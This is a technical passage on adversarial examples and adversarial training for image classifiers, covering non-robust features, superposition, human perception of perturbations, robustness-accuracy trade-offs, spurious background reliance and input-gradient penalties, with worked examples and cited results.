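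Crawford and colleagues have since estimated how common each kind of attack is. For each successful attack on a network, they measured how far it moved the average answer of four other networks trained from different random starts. If that answer moved by less than a tenth of the typical difference in answer between ordinary pictures of the two classes, the attack was probably a bug.

When each colour value could change by at most one brightness level, 64% of successful attacks on an ordinary network fell below this line. The share was 40% at three levels and 0.2% at eight. On an adversarially trained network, it was still 37% at eight levels and 3.5% at 32. Bugs are also easily disrupted. In a separate test, the random crops, flips, rotations and colour shifts used in training restored the correct answer for 86% of attacks designed not to transfer, while 95% of standard attacks still worked.

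The two weaknesses respond to different remedies. Sharpness-aware minimisation, a training method that favours solutions whose loss changes little when the weights change slightly, cut the share of likely bugs at one brightness level from 64% to 28%. But the average length of the change needed to alter the networks' shared features was 0.38, the same as after ordinary training. Adversarial training raised it to 1.61. This supports Engstrom and colleagues' view that a method can remove many bugs and leave the invisible features in place.

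### Whether the features belong to the data

Crawford and colleagues assume that a pattern that influences several networks is a feature of the data, but it could also be a quirk the networks share because they were trained the same way. Li and colleagues tested this by giving the pictures to three methods that learn without labels. One matches altered copies of the same picture, another fills in hidden patches, and the third removes added noise. They then fitted a simple classifier to what each method had learned and compared its accuracy with the accuracy that the same method achieved on natural pictures.

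On CIFAR-10, robust features kept at least 79% of the natural accuracy under every learning method, including ordinary supervised training, while non-robust features kept only 31% under the worst method. On Tiny-ImageNet, which has 200 classes, the figures were 67% and 13%, although supervised training on the non-robust features kept 65%. Attacks transferred well between different network designs trained with labels, but poorly between learning methods. Li and colleagues concluded that non-robust features are shortcuts tied to a learning method rather than real features.

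The comparison is less fair to the invisible features than it looks, because each picture in the non-robust set also shows an unrelated object left over from the random starting picture. A method trained without labels gains little by representing a faint pattern when there is a much stronger one to learn. The result does suggest that mixing learning methods could discourage some non-robust features, but those features remain in the version space of a classifier trained with labels, which demonstrably can use them.

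Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, attribute adversarial examples to the way networks represent features. Under the superposition hypothesis, networks represent more features than they have dimensions, so the directions for different features overlap. These overlaps do little harm on ordinary inputs because few features are active at once, but an attacker can slightly activate many of them together. If a feature overlaps with 200 others by 0.05 each, raising all 200 by 0.1 raises that feature by 1.

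Gorton and Lewis tested whether superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has units, makes networks easier to attack. They used a toy network that had to represent 100 features with 20 hidden units. When they made the features rarer, the network represented more of them and generally became easier to attack. Adversarial training reduced superposition, and features overlapped about twice as much on average in non-robust versions as in robust ones. In a real image network, they could only look for indirect signs. Sparse autoencoders, which break a network's activity down into separate features, reconstructed the activity of robust versions more accurately, as one would expect if their features overlapped less. Gorton and Lewis could not change superposition directly in the real network, so they conclude only that it is at least one cause of vulnerability to attack.

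On this account, the perturbation in the relabelling experiment would activate, through overlaps, a combination of the features that the network normally uses to recognise dogs, and would contain no distinct invisible feature of dogs. A new network could learn the usual features from the perturbation. This would work across separately trained networks only if their features overlapped in similar ways. If this is right, a larger network with less overlap might become robust without giving up any predictive information, whereas if the invisible features are in the data, robustness requires ignoring some of what predicts the label.

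### How sharp the human boundary is

Treating these perturbations as invisible to people is only roughly accurate. Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018) found in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* that perturbations that transfer well between networks also influence people who see the pictures only briefly.

Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023), in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, gave people unlimited time to compare two versions of one picture, each altered to shift networks' output towards a different class. They asked questions such as which version of an omelette picture looked more like a cat. With changes of at most two brightness levels, people chose the version altered towards the class in question 52% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. A network that was not used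 to make the pictures chose it 85.3% of the time. The human effect was reliable across hundreds of participants and grew with the size of the change. Even at 16 levels, though, people made few mistakes about what a picture showed. People respond weakly to some of the same patterns as networks, but would not cite those patterns as reasons for classifying a picture.

Other experiments used images that look strange, such as television static that a network confidently labels as an object. *Humans can decipher adversarial images* reports that people can anticipate the machine's labels for many of these. *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* attributes most of that agreement to educated guesses from superficial features such as colour, helped by a short list of possible answers. When experiments controlled for these factors, agreement dropped to near chance. These studies provide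 little evidence about small changes to natural photographs.

The largest effects on people come from changes made with adversarially trained (robust) networks. Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023), in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, showed people altered photographs for a fifth of a second and asked them to choose among the nine classes of Restricted ImageNet. The changes had a length of up to 30, ten times the limit that Ilyas and colleagues used on those classes, but well below the usual distance between two natural photographs. Changes made with an ordinary network had almost no effect, while changes of the same length made with an adversarially trained network led people to choose a class other than the original about 90% of the time. When the researchers aimed for a particular class, people chose it 60% of the time, against 11% by chance. Longer viewing,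 up to 0.8 seconds, made little difference.

Whether a feature is robust therefore depends on the limit, which only approximates what people can see. With the limit set at a length of 30, some features that people use to tell a dog from a frog are non-robust.

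## Adversarial training

Adversarial training, which trains a model on inputs altered to mislead it, is the standard way to make a network ignore non-robust features. The developer's choice of which alterations to allow determines which features the method discourages.

### The min-max objective and the training loop

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, gave the method its usual form:

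min_θ E[ max_{δ ∈ S} L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Here θ stands for the model's parameters, L for its loss and S for the set of allowed changes δ. The inner maximum is the attack and the outer minimum is the training. If the final value is close to zero, almost no allowed change can fool the model, however an attacker searches for it.

In their CIFAR-10 experiments, each colour value could change by up to 8 of its 255 brightness levels. Training repeats five steps:

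1. Start from a random point within the limit around the training picture.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to every colour value, and move each value two levels in the direction that raises the loss.
3. Pull any value that has moved more than eight levels from the original back to the limit. This is the projection in "projected gradient descent", the attack's usual name.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the attack has taken seven steps.
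5. Update the model's parameters to lower the loss on the resulting picture, keeping the original label.

Because the loss surface is complicated, the attack could get stuck far below the worst-case loss. Mądry and colleagues checked for this by restarting the attack from 100,000 random points around each of several pictures. The attacks ended at many different places, but with very similar losses and no extreme outliers. The update in step 5 also needs justification, because the worst change depends on the parameters that the update alters. A classical result, Danskin's theorem, shows that the update still lowers the worst-case loss if the loss is smooth and the attack is exact. Neither condition strictly holds for these networks, but the loss under attack fell steadily during training.

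Adversarial training requires a strong attack and a large network. When Mądry and colleagues trained networks against large one-step attacks, the networks learned to recognise the narrow set of images those attacks produce but remained vulnerable to attacks with more steps. Small networks trained against the full multi-step attack assigned every image to the same class. The best CIFAR-10 network classified 45.8% of test images correctly under a 20-step attack.

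### Why the attack discourages non-robust features

In the earlier example, an animal's shape sets one input value to +1 or −1 and its texture sets another to +0.1 or −0.1. A rule can rescale both values to ±1 and add them with weight a on shape and weight b on texture. Every such rule with a + b = 1 gives the correct class a score of 1, so ordinary training does not distinguish between them.

An attacker who can make changes of length 0.5 can lower the score for the correct class by up to 0.5·√(a² + 100b²). The factor of 100 comes from rescaling, which magnifies any change to the texture tenfold. With equal weights, the score falls from 1 to −1.51 and the rule gives the wrong answer. With all the weight on shape, it falls only to 0.50. The loss under attack is lowest when the texture has a hundredth of the shape's weight, so adversarial training nearly, but not completely, eliminates the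 rule's use of texture.

Ilyas and colleagues worked out the effect for a model with two classes, where inputs from class y = ±1 follow a normal distribution with mean y·μ and covariance Σ. The learner estimates both quantities and classifies an input x by the sign of xᵀΣ⁻¹μ. If the features are independent, each one's weight is its mean divided by its variance. Ordinary training recovers the true μ and Σ. Their Theorem 2 shows that training against changes of limited length also recovers the true mean, but replaces the covariance with

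Σ_r = ½Σ + (1/λ)·I + √( (1/λ)·Σ + ¼Σ² )

where I is the identity matrix and λ becomes smaller as the attack becomes stronger, up to some maximum strength. With almost no attack, 1/λ is near zero and Σ_r equals Σ. A stronger attack adds between 1/λ and 2/λ to the variance in every direction. That hardly affects a feature whose variance is already large, but it swamps one whose variance is small.

For example, suppose the shape has mean 1 and variance 1, and the texture has mean 0.1 and variance 0.0025. The texture is more reliable because its mean is two standard deviations from zero, while the shape's is one. The table shows how much each contributes to the score of an average input, and the angle between the classifier's gradient and the line joining the two class means.

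| Training | Contributions, shape to texture | Angle |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1 to 4 | 83° |
| Adversarial, λ = 10 | 10 to 1 | 40° |
| Adversarial, λ = 1 | 40 to 1 | 8° |

An ordinary classifier's gradient is almost perpendicular to the direction in which the classes visibly differ. Adversarial training turns the gradient towards that direction.

Ilyas and colleagues therefore describe adversarial training as a prior on features, set by the distance measure that limits the attacker. The formula does not include what people can see. If a camera recorded the texture at twenty times the strength, the texture's mean would be 2 and its variance 1. It would carry the same information, but adversarial training would now favour it over the shape. The method favours human-like features in photographs only to the extent that small changes in pixel values are also hard for people to see.

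### Features that look more human

That overlap is considerable. In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) plotted the gradient of the loss at each pixel. It looked like noise for ordinary networks, but followed edges and other visible parts of the object for adversarially trained ones. They then attacked the networks with much larger changes than those used in training. Images altered to fool ordinary networks looked like noisy originals, while those altered to fool adversarially trained networks often resembled another class. They judged these results by eye, but Gaziv and colleagues later confirmed the effect in experiments with people.

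In *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations*, Engstrom, Tsipras and colleagues (2019) used the procedure behind the robustified pictures. They adjusted one picture until a network's last hidden layer responded to it much as it did to a second picture. The adjusted picture still looked like the first when the network was ordinary, but came to look like the second when the network was robust, even if the second belonged to a class absent from training.

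Researchers call such gradients perceptually aligned, and other methods besides adversarial training also produce them. Kaur, Cohen and Lipton (2019), in *Are Perceptually-Aligned Gradients a General Property of Robust Classifiers?*, found them under randomised smoothing, which averages a classifier's answers over many noisy copies of an input. Ganz, Kawar and Elad (2022), in *Do Perceptually Aligned Gradients Imply Robustness?*, trained networks directly to have aligned gradients, and the networks became more robust. However, *On the Benefits of Models with Perceptually-Aligned Gradients* (2020) reports that training against very small changes produces aligned gradients without much robustness.

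*Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?* (Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju, 2023) offers a likely explanation. Natural pictures fill only a thin region, or manifold, of all possible combinations of pixel values. To tell classes apart, a network needs to be sensitive only to some changes within this region, so robust training can, without raising the training loss, remove its sensitivity to changes that lead out of the region. The remaining gradient then points in directions in which real pictures vary.

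Srinivas and colleagues tested this by comparing classifiers' gradients with those of an image generator. As they strengthened the robust training, the similarity rose to a peak. When they strengthened it further, the networks also began to ignore differences between real pictures, and both similarity and accuracy fell.

Their theory also shows why an aligned gradient is weak evidence that a network uses endorsed features. The theory divides a picture into a signal, which carries information about the label, and a distractor, which is independent of the label. If cows usually stand in pastures, the pasture is part of the signal, so a gradient that highlights grass would count as aligned even though grass is not an endorsed feature.

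### Comparing robust networks with people

*Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, 2026) tested whether robust networks and people sort pictures in the same way. The study took four of the strongest robust classifiers for ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. It used an image generator to search for pictures on which two classifiers disagreed, such as one that the first labelled a lion and the second a garbage truck. Sixty people then chose between the two labels, with ten judging each of the 1,008 pictures.

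Each classifier matched people's choices between 48.6% and 51.3% of the time, which is chance level, on pictures designed to expose its flaws. The majority choice of the other participants predicted an individual's choice at least 85% of the time, so people were not guessing. The classifiers' agreement with people stayed near chance even on pictures that all ten participants put in the same class.

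These pictures target each classifier's weaknesses, so the result may exaggerate the general difference. Reznik and colleagues therefore also tested 17 robust classifiers that had not been used to make the pictures. These classifiers agreed with individual people 67.3% of the time, while two people agreed with each other 81.3% of the time. The more robust classifiers did not agree with people more often. The study did not include ordinary networks, so it can't show how much adversarial training helps.

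Other comparisons suggest adversarial training helps somewhat. Feather and colleagues made pictures that produced the same responses in a network's inner layers as a natural photograph, and asked people to classify them. According to the summary in *Model Metamers Reveal Invariances in Graph Neural Networks* (2025), people could rarely recognise pictures made from the deeper layers. Adversarial training improved recognition more than anything else the researchers tried, but did not close the gap between people and the network. *Alignment and Adversarial Robustness* (2025) found only a weak average correlation between robustness and similarity to human vision across a large set of vision models.

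Reznik and colleagues point out that the training objective constrains a network only within a small distance of natural images. It does not directly specify where the boundary between two classes should run elsewhere.

### Why robust training can favour the background

Even when a robust network gives the same answer as people, it may rely on something they would reject. Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi (2022) showed in *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness* that adversarial training can increase this reliance. Their argument starts from a linear model that predicts a number Y from an input X using weights θ, with squared loss.

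Write r for the error, Y − ⟨X, θ⟩. A change δ to the input turns the error into r − ⟨δ, θ⟩. If the attacker's limit is ‖δ‖_p ≤ ε, Hölder's inequality gives

|⟨δ, θ⟩| ≤ ε·‖θ‖_q, where 1/p + 1/q = 1

Some allowed change reaches this bound, and the attacker can choose its sign so that it adds to the existing error. The worst squared loss is therefore

( |r| + ε·‖θ‖_q )²

The attacker's distance measure thus determines which norm of the weights training keeps small. Suppose a spurious feature is an exact copy of the core feature in the training data. A model can put one unit of weight on the core feature or split it equally between the two. Both options give the same predictions on that data, and so the same error r.

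| What the attacker's limit applies to | Norm of θ in the loss | Core feature only | Equal split |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of all changes (ℓ1) | Largest weight | 1 | 0.5 |
| Length of the change (ℓ2) | Length | 1 | 0.71 |
| Largest single change (ℓ∞) | Sum of weights | 1 | 1 |

With an error of 0.2 and ε = 0.5, splitting the weight evenly between two features lowers the worst loss against an ℓ2 attacker from 0.49 to 0.31. The attacker has to divide a perturbation of limited size between the two features, so training pushes the model to use both. An ℓ∞ attacker can change every feature by the full ε, so the loss stays at 0.49.

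This protection disappears if the spurious feature has larger values. If the copy is three times as large as the core feature, a weight of 1/3 on the copy makes the same predictions, and the sum of weights drops from 1 to 1/3. Training against an ℓ∞ attacker then pushes the model to stop using the core feature entirely.

Moayeri and colleagues found the same pattern in simulations where the correlation was imperfect, a less extreme case than an exact copy. Reliance on spurious features grew with the strength of ℓ1 and ℓ2 attacks, and with the strength of ℓ∞ attacks if the spurious features were large.

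### Tests on image classifiers

They then examined twenty adversarially trained ImageNet classifiers, one for each combination of two network sizes, two attack types (ℓ2 and ℓ∞) and five limits on attack size. The clearest evidence comes from two benchmarks that use images of objects pasted onto new backgrounds.

ImageNet-9 replaces a picture's background with one from either another picture of the same class or a random picture. The difference in accuracy between the two shows how much a model relies on backgrounds. Nine of the ten ℓ2 models and five of the ten ℓ∞ models had a larger difference than ordinary networks. Random backgrounds lowered the larger ordinary network's accuracy by 9.7%, and lowered accuracy by 18.9% for the same design trained against ℓ2 changes of length up to 5.

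In the second benchmark, Waterbirds, models classify birds as waterbirds or landbirds, and 95% of the training birds appear on the matching background. All ten ℓ2 models and six of the ten ℓ∞ models lost more accuracy than ordinary networks when the background did not match. The researchers had retrained only the final layer on these birds, so the earlier layers were never trained on the correlation. Adversarial training on ImageNet had apparently already made backgrounds easier to use relative to the birds themselves.

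Moayeri and colleagues added noise either to the important region of a picture or to the rest on two further datasets, RIVAL10 and Salient ImageNet-1M. ℓ2 adversarial training made models relatively less sensitive to the important region on both datasets, but ℓ∞ adversarial training did so only on RIVAL10, which has ten broad classes. Moayeri and colleagues conjecture that backgrounds differ less among the 1,000 finer classes of Salient ImageNet-1M, which would make the backgrounds small-scale features in the sense of the theory.

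The fifth benchmark, ObjectNet, shows household objects in unfamiliar settings. Robust models did worse on it than their lower accuracy on ordinary pictures would predict. This result is weaker evidence about backgrounds because ObjectNet also varies viewpoint and rotation, which changes how the object itself looks.

A spurious feature can improve robust accuracy, the usual measure of success. Moayeri and colleagues tinted CIFAR-10 pictures slightly red or green according to their class. Networks trained on tints that correlated more strongly with class were more accurate under attack, as long as the test pictures had the same tints. A developer who selects models by robust accuracy may therefore favor those that rely on such a feature.

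### When ℓ∞ attacks help

Wang, Pan and Wang (2026), in *On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness*, found conditions under which the effect reverses. They studied linear classifiers with one core and one spurious feature, trained on data where the two usually agreed and tested on data where they agreed half the time. ℓ∞ perturbations improved test accuracy over a wide range of conditions when the training correlation was moderate, but when it was very strong, they helped only if the core feature separated the classes better than the spurious one did. ℓ2 perturbations generally did not help.

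A simple average suggests why. Suppose the core and spurious features typically have values of +1 or −1, and the spurious one matches the label in 70% of training examples. Its average contribution towards the correct label is 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4, while the core feature's is 1. An ℓ∞ attacker with ε = 0.1 reduces each by 0.1, which is a tenth of the core feature's contribution but a quarter of the spurious feature's. If the spurious values are twice as large and match the label 95% of the time, their average contribution is 1.8, and the attacker removes only an eighteenth of it. An ℓ2 attacker changes features with larger weights more, so the weaker feature doesn't lose a disproportionate share of its contribution.

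In both studies, ℓ2 training tends to increase spurious reliance, and ℓ∞ training does so when the spurious feature is the stronger one. They differ on whether ℓ∞ training can reduce spurious reliance, largely because their ordinary classifiers differ in how much they have to begin with. In the linear model of Moayeri and colleagues, the core features contain everything the inputs reveal about the label, so ordinary training puts no weight on the spurious features and leaves no reliance to reduce. In the newer model, the core feature is sometimes misleading, so an ordinary classifier already uses the spurious one.

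The evidence for a benefit is still weak. Wang and colleagues' calculations used only synthetic data and very small perturbations. Most of their analysis replaced adversarial training with a single round of attacks on a trained classifier, although full adversarial training gave similar results in their experiments. On real photographs, half of the ℓ∞ models in the ImageNet-9 test relied on backgrounds more than ordinary networks did.

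### What remains of the three-feature example

In the example with 64 rules, each picture has a shape, a background and a faint texture. If the allowed changes can flip only the texture, attacks on the training pictures 000 and 111 produce 001 and 110. A rule must then label 001 a camel and 110 a cow. The other four of the eight inputs can have either label, so 2⁴ = 16 rules remain.

A complete ban on texture left only four rules, because it applied to every input. Adversarial training applies only near the training pictures, and 12 of the 16 rules that survive it still use texture elsewhere. One of the 12 goes with the majority of the three features. It withstands every attack on the training pictures, but when a cow stands on sand, shape and background disagree, so the answer depends on the invisible texture. Real networks may avoid some of these rules, since robustness often carries over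 to new pictures, but the training objective does not exclude them.

The other four remaining rules are shape, background, and their AND and OR combinations. No attack of the usual size can distinguish them. By the earlier estimate, turning a pasture into a beach takes a change of length 55, eleven times the limit of 5 in the ImageNet-9 example. Isolating the shape rule now takes four additional labels, one for each open input. It took six before adversarial training and would take two after a complete ban on texture.

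## What adversarial training costs in accuracy

A model that ignores a faint texture loses any information the texture carries about the label. Whether this lowers its accuracy on ordinary inputs (clean accuracy) depends on how well the remaining features predict the label.

### When accuracy and robustness conflict

Tsipras and colleagues constructed a case in which some loss of accuracy is unavoidable. The label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability. One strong feature equals y with probability 0.95 and −y otherwise. Each of d weak features is drawn from a normal distribution with mean ηy and variance 1, where η = 3/√d. With 10,000 weak features, η is 0.03, and each has the right sign only 51% of the time.

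Their average is much more reliable. Its mean is ηy and its standard deviation is 1/√d, so the mean is three standard deviations from zero and the average has the correct sign 99.9% of the time. But an attacker who can shift every feature by 2η, here 0.06, can move the mean from ηy to −ηy, which makes the sign correct only 0.1% of the time. The same shift cannot change the sign of the strong feature, so a rule that uses only that feature is 95% accurate with or without the attack.

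No rule does well on both counts. Tsipras and colleagues prove that any classifier with a clean accuracy of at least 1 − δ has, against this attacker, a robust accuracy of at most

(p / (1 − p)) · δ

where p is the probability that the strong feature is right. For p = 0.95 the factor is 19. A classifier with 96% clean accuracy can therefore have at most 76% robust accuracy, and one with 99% can have at most 19%.

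The factor of 19 comes from inputs that no classifier can tell apart. When an attacker shifts the weak features of an input with label +1 and a correct strong feature, the result looks just like an ordinary input with label −1 and a wrong strong feature. A classifier that gets one right must get the other wrong. Inputs with a wrong strong feature make up 5% of the ordinary data, and their attacked lookalikes make up 95% of the attacked data. A classifier with 1% clean error can be wrong on at most a fifth of the 5%, so it can be right on at most a fifth of the 95%, which is 19%. More training data would not raise this limit, because it follows from the data distribution.

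The conflict arises only when the strong feature sometimes indicates the wrong class. Ilyas and colleagues describe a similar distribution on which one rule is perfectly accurate and perfectly robust. Many other rules are just as accurate, and ordinary training finds a fragile one, while adversarial training finds the robust one without losing accuracy. There is also no conflict in the earlier example with shape values of ±1 and texture values of ±0.1, because shape alone classifies every animal correctly.

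Whether adversarial training lowers accuracy depends partly on the size of the dataset. When Tsipras and colleagues trained networks on small samples, adversarial training raised clean accuracy, most clearly on handwritten digits. On the full datasets it lowered clean accuracy, and training against stronger attacks lowered it more. The bounds of Pukdee and colleagues follow the same pattern.

### The cost on real models

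Papers on robust models usually report clean and robust accuracy but not the clean accuracy of an ordinary model. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compares the clean accuracy of 186 robust models with that of ordinary models. The robust models come from RobustBench, a public leaderboard that tests models with AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks. The table gives their average shortfall in clean accuracy, in percentage points. CIFAR-100 is a version of CIFAR-10 with 100 classes.

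| Dataset and attack limit | Robust models | Behind the same architecture | Behind the same or a related architecture | Behind the best ordinary model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8 levels per value (ℓ∞) | 98 | 7.9 | 7.6 | 12.0 |
| CIFAR-10, length 0.5 (ℓ2) | 20 | 4.0 | 3.5 | 7.7 |
| CIFAR-100, 8 levels per value (ℓ∞) | 38 | 14.0 | 17.5 | 29.5 |
| ImageNet, 4 levels per value (ℓ∞) | 30 | 8.5 | 8.5 | 17.9 |

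The last column overstates the effect of adversarial training because the best ordinary models also differ in architecture, size and training data. On ImageNet, 9.4 points of the 17.9-point gap are between the best ordinary model and the robust models' ordinary counterparts. The same-architecture comparison removes most of this difference, but Bunzel found published figures for exact matches for only 90 models, including nine in the second row and ten in the third.

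Even exactly matched models differ in more than adversarial training. Bunzel took the ordinary accuracies from papers and model collections with different training recipes, and for many ImageNet models used results from an older recipe although a better one exists. Many recent robust models also trained on millions of computer-generated images, unlike their ordinary counterparts. Both differences make the accuracy loss look smaller than it is. On the other hand, the averages include models from as far back as 2018 and some failed defences. Four of the 98 models in the first row have a robust accuracy below 2%.

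*A Light Recipe to Train Robust Vision Transformers* (2022) comes closer to a controlled comparison. It reports training three sizes of one transformer design on ImageNet, with both ordinary and adversarial training. Ordinary training reached between 80.4% and 82.7% accuracy, and adversarial training lowered accuracy by about ten points.

Adversarial training can reduce accuracy much less on CIFAR-10. RobustBench lists a WideResNet-28-10, a common network design, with 94.78% clean accuracy and 0% robust accuracy after standard training. The same design, trained adversarially with 20 million generated images, has 92.44% clean accuracy and 67.31% robust accuracy. Its clean accuracy is 2.3 points lower, although the standard network might also have improved with the extra images.

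The most robust CIFAR-10 model in Bunzel's tables, MeanSparse, has 93.6% clean and 75.28% robust accuracy. (The captions to Bunzel's figures give lower maximums, but the tables agree with the leaderboard.) MeanSparse adds an operation to an already trained robust network. RobustBench now lists its robust accuracy as 73.10%, because a stronger attack got past the added operation. The unmodified network therefore ranks first, with 93.68% clean and 73.71% robust accuracy.

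That leaderboard has no entry from after 2024, and *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) still lists the same network as number one. *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness* (Wu, Song and colleagues, 2025) reports a transformer that does better, with 95.76% clean and 74.97% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10. On CIFAR-100 it reached 82.45% clean and 44.07% robust accuracy, compared with 75.22% and 42.66% for the top RobustBench model.

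### Whether scale closes the gap

*Revisiting the Adversarial Robustness-Accuracy Tradeoff in Robot Learning* (2022) reported that larger models were more accurate under adversarial training and suggested that still larger transformers might close the gap entirely. Wu and colleagues' results fit the first finding. Their smaller transformer had 94.35% clean and 71.31% robust accuracy, while the larger one, trained five times as long, had 95.76% and 74.97%.

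Generated pictures raised accuracy even more. The smaller transformer reached 77.2% clean accuracy when trained only on the original CIFAR-10 training set, and 94.4% when nine tenths of its training pictures were generated. But the median ordinary model in Bunzel's comparison scores 98.9% on CIFAR-10 and 91.0% on CIFAR-100, so even the larger transformer is about three points behind on CIFAR-10 and more than eight behind on CIFAR-100.

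Robust accuracy has further to go, and Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, estimated how far scale could take it. They trained networks of eight sizes on between 5 and 100 million generated pictures of varying quality, then fitted the loss to a formula which, for perfect pictures, reads

L = A/N^α + B/D^β + E

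Here N is the number of parameters and D the number of training pictures. The first two terms shrink as N and D grow, but E does not. The accuracy the formula predicts on CIFAR-10 levels off near 90%. Reaching that level would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, hundreds of millions of times as many as the researchers used for their best network, which now leads the leaderboard.

They then tested whether people could do better. Under AutoAttack, that network had misclassified 2,629 of the 10,000 test pictures, including those it got wrong without an attack. Three people classified the attacked versions of these pictures and got about 64% right on average. Assuming they would have got all the other pictures right, their overall accuracy would be 90.46%.

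Bartoldson and colleagues used these answers and those of GPT-4 to judge that 727 of the attacked pictures no longer matched their labels. Some had become unrecognisable. For 39% of the 727, most of the people gave the same wrong answer as the network, because the attack had changed the picture to show a recognisable object of another class. Without the 727 pictures, the network's robust accuracy rises to 79.49% and the human estimate to 96.46%.

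The agreement between the two figures near 90% is weaker evidence than it looks, because the formula extrapolates far beyond any network the researchers trained and the three people were members of the research team. The altered pictures still matter for the accuracy lost to adversarial training, because preliminary tests showed that attacks during training can produce them too. If an attack makes a horse look like a dog and training keeps the label "horse", the network learns to disregard features that people would endorse. A limit of eight brightness levels is evidently too large for some of these small pictures.

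In *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025) found that more training data and larger models also help against visible changes such as coloured masks, shifts in style and added objects. Across 36 vision models, a tenfold increase in training data was associated with a 3.2-point drop in the rate of successful attacks, and a tenfold increase in parameters with a 13.4-point drop. Most of these models had ordinary training, and the attackers had no access to their gradients, so the results provide little evidence about the small, optimised changes that AutoAttack makes.

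### How much of the cost comes from the method

Some of the loss comes from how developers set up the training. Wu and colleagues used a common variant of adversarial training in which an adjustable weight balances clean accuracy against robust accuracy. Raising the weight from 2 to 6 lowered clean accuracy from 95.2% to 93.1% and did not improve robust accuracy, which went from 71.2% to 70.7%.

Wang and Liu (2025), in *Failure Cases Are Better Learned But Boundary Says Sorry*, argue that the standard training objective is partly responsible for the loss of accuracy. They compared an adversarially trained network's raw class scores before and after an attack, and found that the scores changed less when the attack succeeded than when it failed. The network was already very stable on the pictures it got wrong, but they lay too close to the boundary between classes. This differs from the usual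 explanation, which is that networks have not learned the hardest attacked pictures well enough. Wang and Liu argue that training for even more stability on these pictures distorts the boundary. Their method instead trains the scores to change steadily along the path from the original picture to the attacked one.

Newer methods reduce the accuracy loss, but only slightly. *Robust Alignment* (2026) reports 56.4% clean and 27.6% robust accuracy for its method with a small network on CIFAR-100, compared with 54.1% and 25.2% for a method from 2020. Bunzel gives a clean accuracy of 72.9% for the same design with ordinary training, which is still more than 16 points higher than the newer method's. In *Generalist++*, Wang, Mo and colleagues (2025) train separate networks on clean and attacked pictures and repeatedly average their parameters, which also reduces the accuracy loss without removing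 it. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) still describes a modest drop in clean accuracy as a common trade-off.

### When robust features transfer better

A robust network can be worse than an ordinary one at its original task but a better starting point for a new task. In *Do Adversarially Robust ImageNet Models Transfer Better?*, Salman, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) adapted ordinary and adversarially trained ImageNet networks to twelve other image collections. They did this both by freezing the network and training only a linear classifier on its last layer of features, and by retraining the whole network.

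| New task | Frozen: ordinary | Frozen: robust | Retrained: ordinary | Retrained: robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 81.3% | 95.5% | 97.7% | 98.7% |
| CIFAR-100 | 60.1% | 81.2% | 86.2% | 89.2% |
| Aircraft | 38.5% | 44.2% | 86.2% | 86.3% |
| Food | 65.7% | 69.3% | 88.6% | 89.1% |
| Flowers | 91.8% | 92.1% | 97.1% | 96.9% |
| Average of all twelve | 68.5% | 73.6% | 86.6% | 87.3% |

With frozen features, the robust networks did better on all twelve tasks, though by less than a quarter of a point on three of them. Retraining the whole network removed most of the advantage. The robust networks were also better starting points for locating and outlining objects in pictures.

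Among equally robust networks, those with higher accuracy on ImageNet, the original task, transferred better. But robustness could outweigh a large loss of ImageNet accuracy. One design scored 73.7% on ImageNet after ordinary training and 56.8% after adversarial training, yet the robust version did better on CIFAR-10, with 97.3% accuracy versus 96.1%.

These gains often came from very weak attacks. Salman and colleagues chose the best attack strength for each task, using separate training runs to avoid favouring lucky results. The best limits on the length of the change were 3 for CIFAR-10 and 1 for CIFAR-100, but roughly a tenth as large for the other ten tasks. A change of length 0.3, spread evenly over an ImageNet picture, shifts each colour value by about a fifth of one brightness level. Salman and colleagues suggest that tasks with finer distinctions need weaker attacks because a stronger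 attack would suppress the details that separate the classes. A weak attack can also improve accuracy on the original task. *RobustART* (2021) reports that partly adversarial training with a limit of half a brightness level raised the clean ImageNet accuracy of transformers but lowered that of convolutional networks.

A network can transfer better and still rely on features people would not endorse. These tests measure accuracy on new pictures from the same collections, where the background can still predict the label. Most of the robust networks that Moayeri and colleagues adapted to Waterbirds relied on the background more than ordinary networks did.

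## Penalties on input gradients

Adversarial training can't single out a pasture, because removing one takes a large change. But if someone marks the pasture in an image, developers can penalise a model for responding to it. Ross and colleagues did this by penalising the input gradient at the marked pixels. If a pixel's gradient is zero, a slight change to that pixel leaves the output almost unchanged.

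### The loss, term by term

For N training examples with D input values each and K classes, training minimises

L = −Σ_n Σ_k y_nk·log ŷ_nk + λ₁·Σ_n Σ_d ( A_nd · ∂/∂x_nd Σ_k log ŷ_nk )² + λ₂·Σ_i θ_i²

The first term is the ordinary training loss. y_nk is 1 for the correct class of example n and 0 for the others, and ŷ_nk is the probability the model gives to class k for that example. The term is small when the model gives the correct classes high probabilities.

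The second term contains the human input. The mask A_nd is 1 if someone has marked input value d of example n as irrelevant, and 0 otherwise. For each marked value, the term adds up the log probabilities of all classes, takes the derivative of that sum with respect to the value, and squares it. Unmarked values add nothing, so people don't have to annotate every example. The weight λ₁ sets the strength of the penalty. The third term is a common penalty that keeps the parameters θ small.

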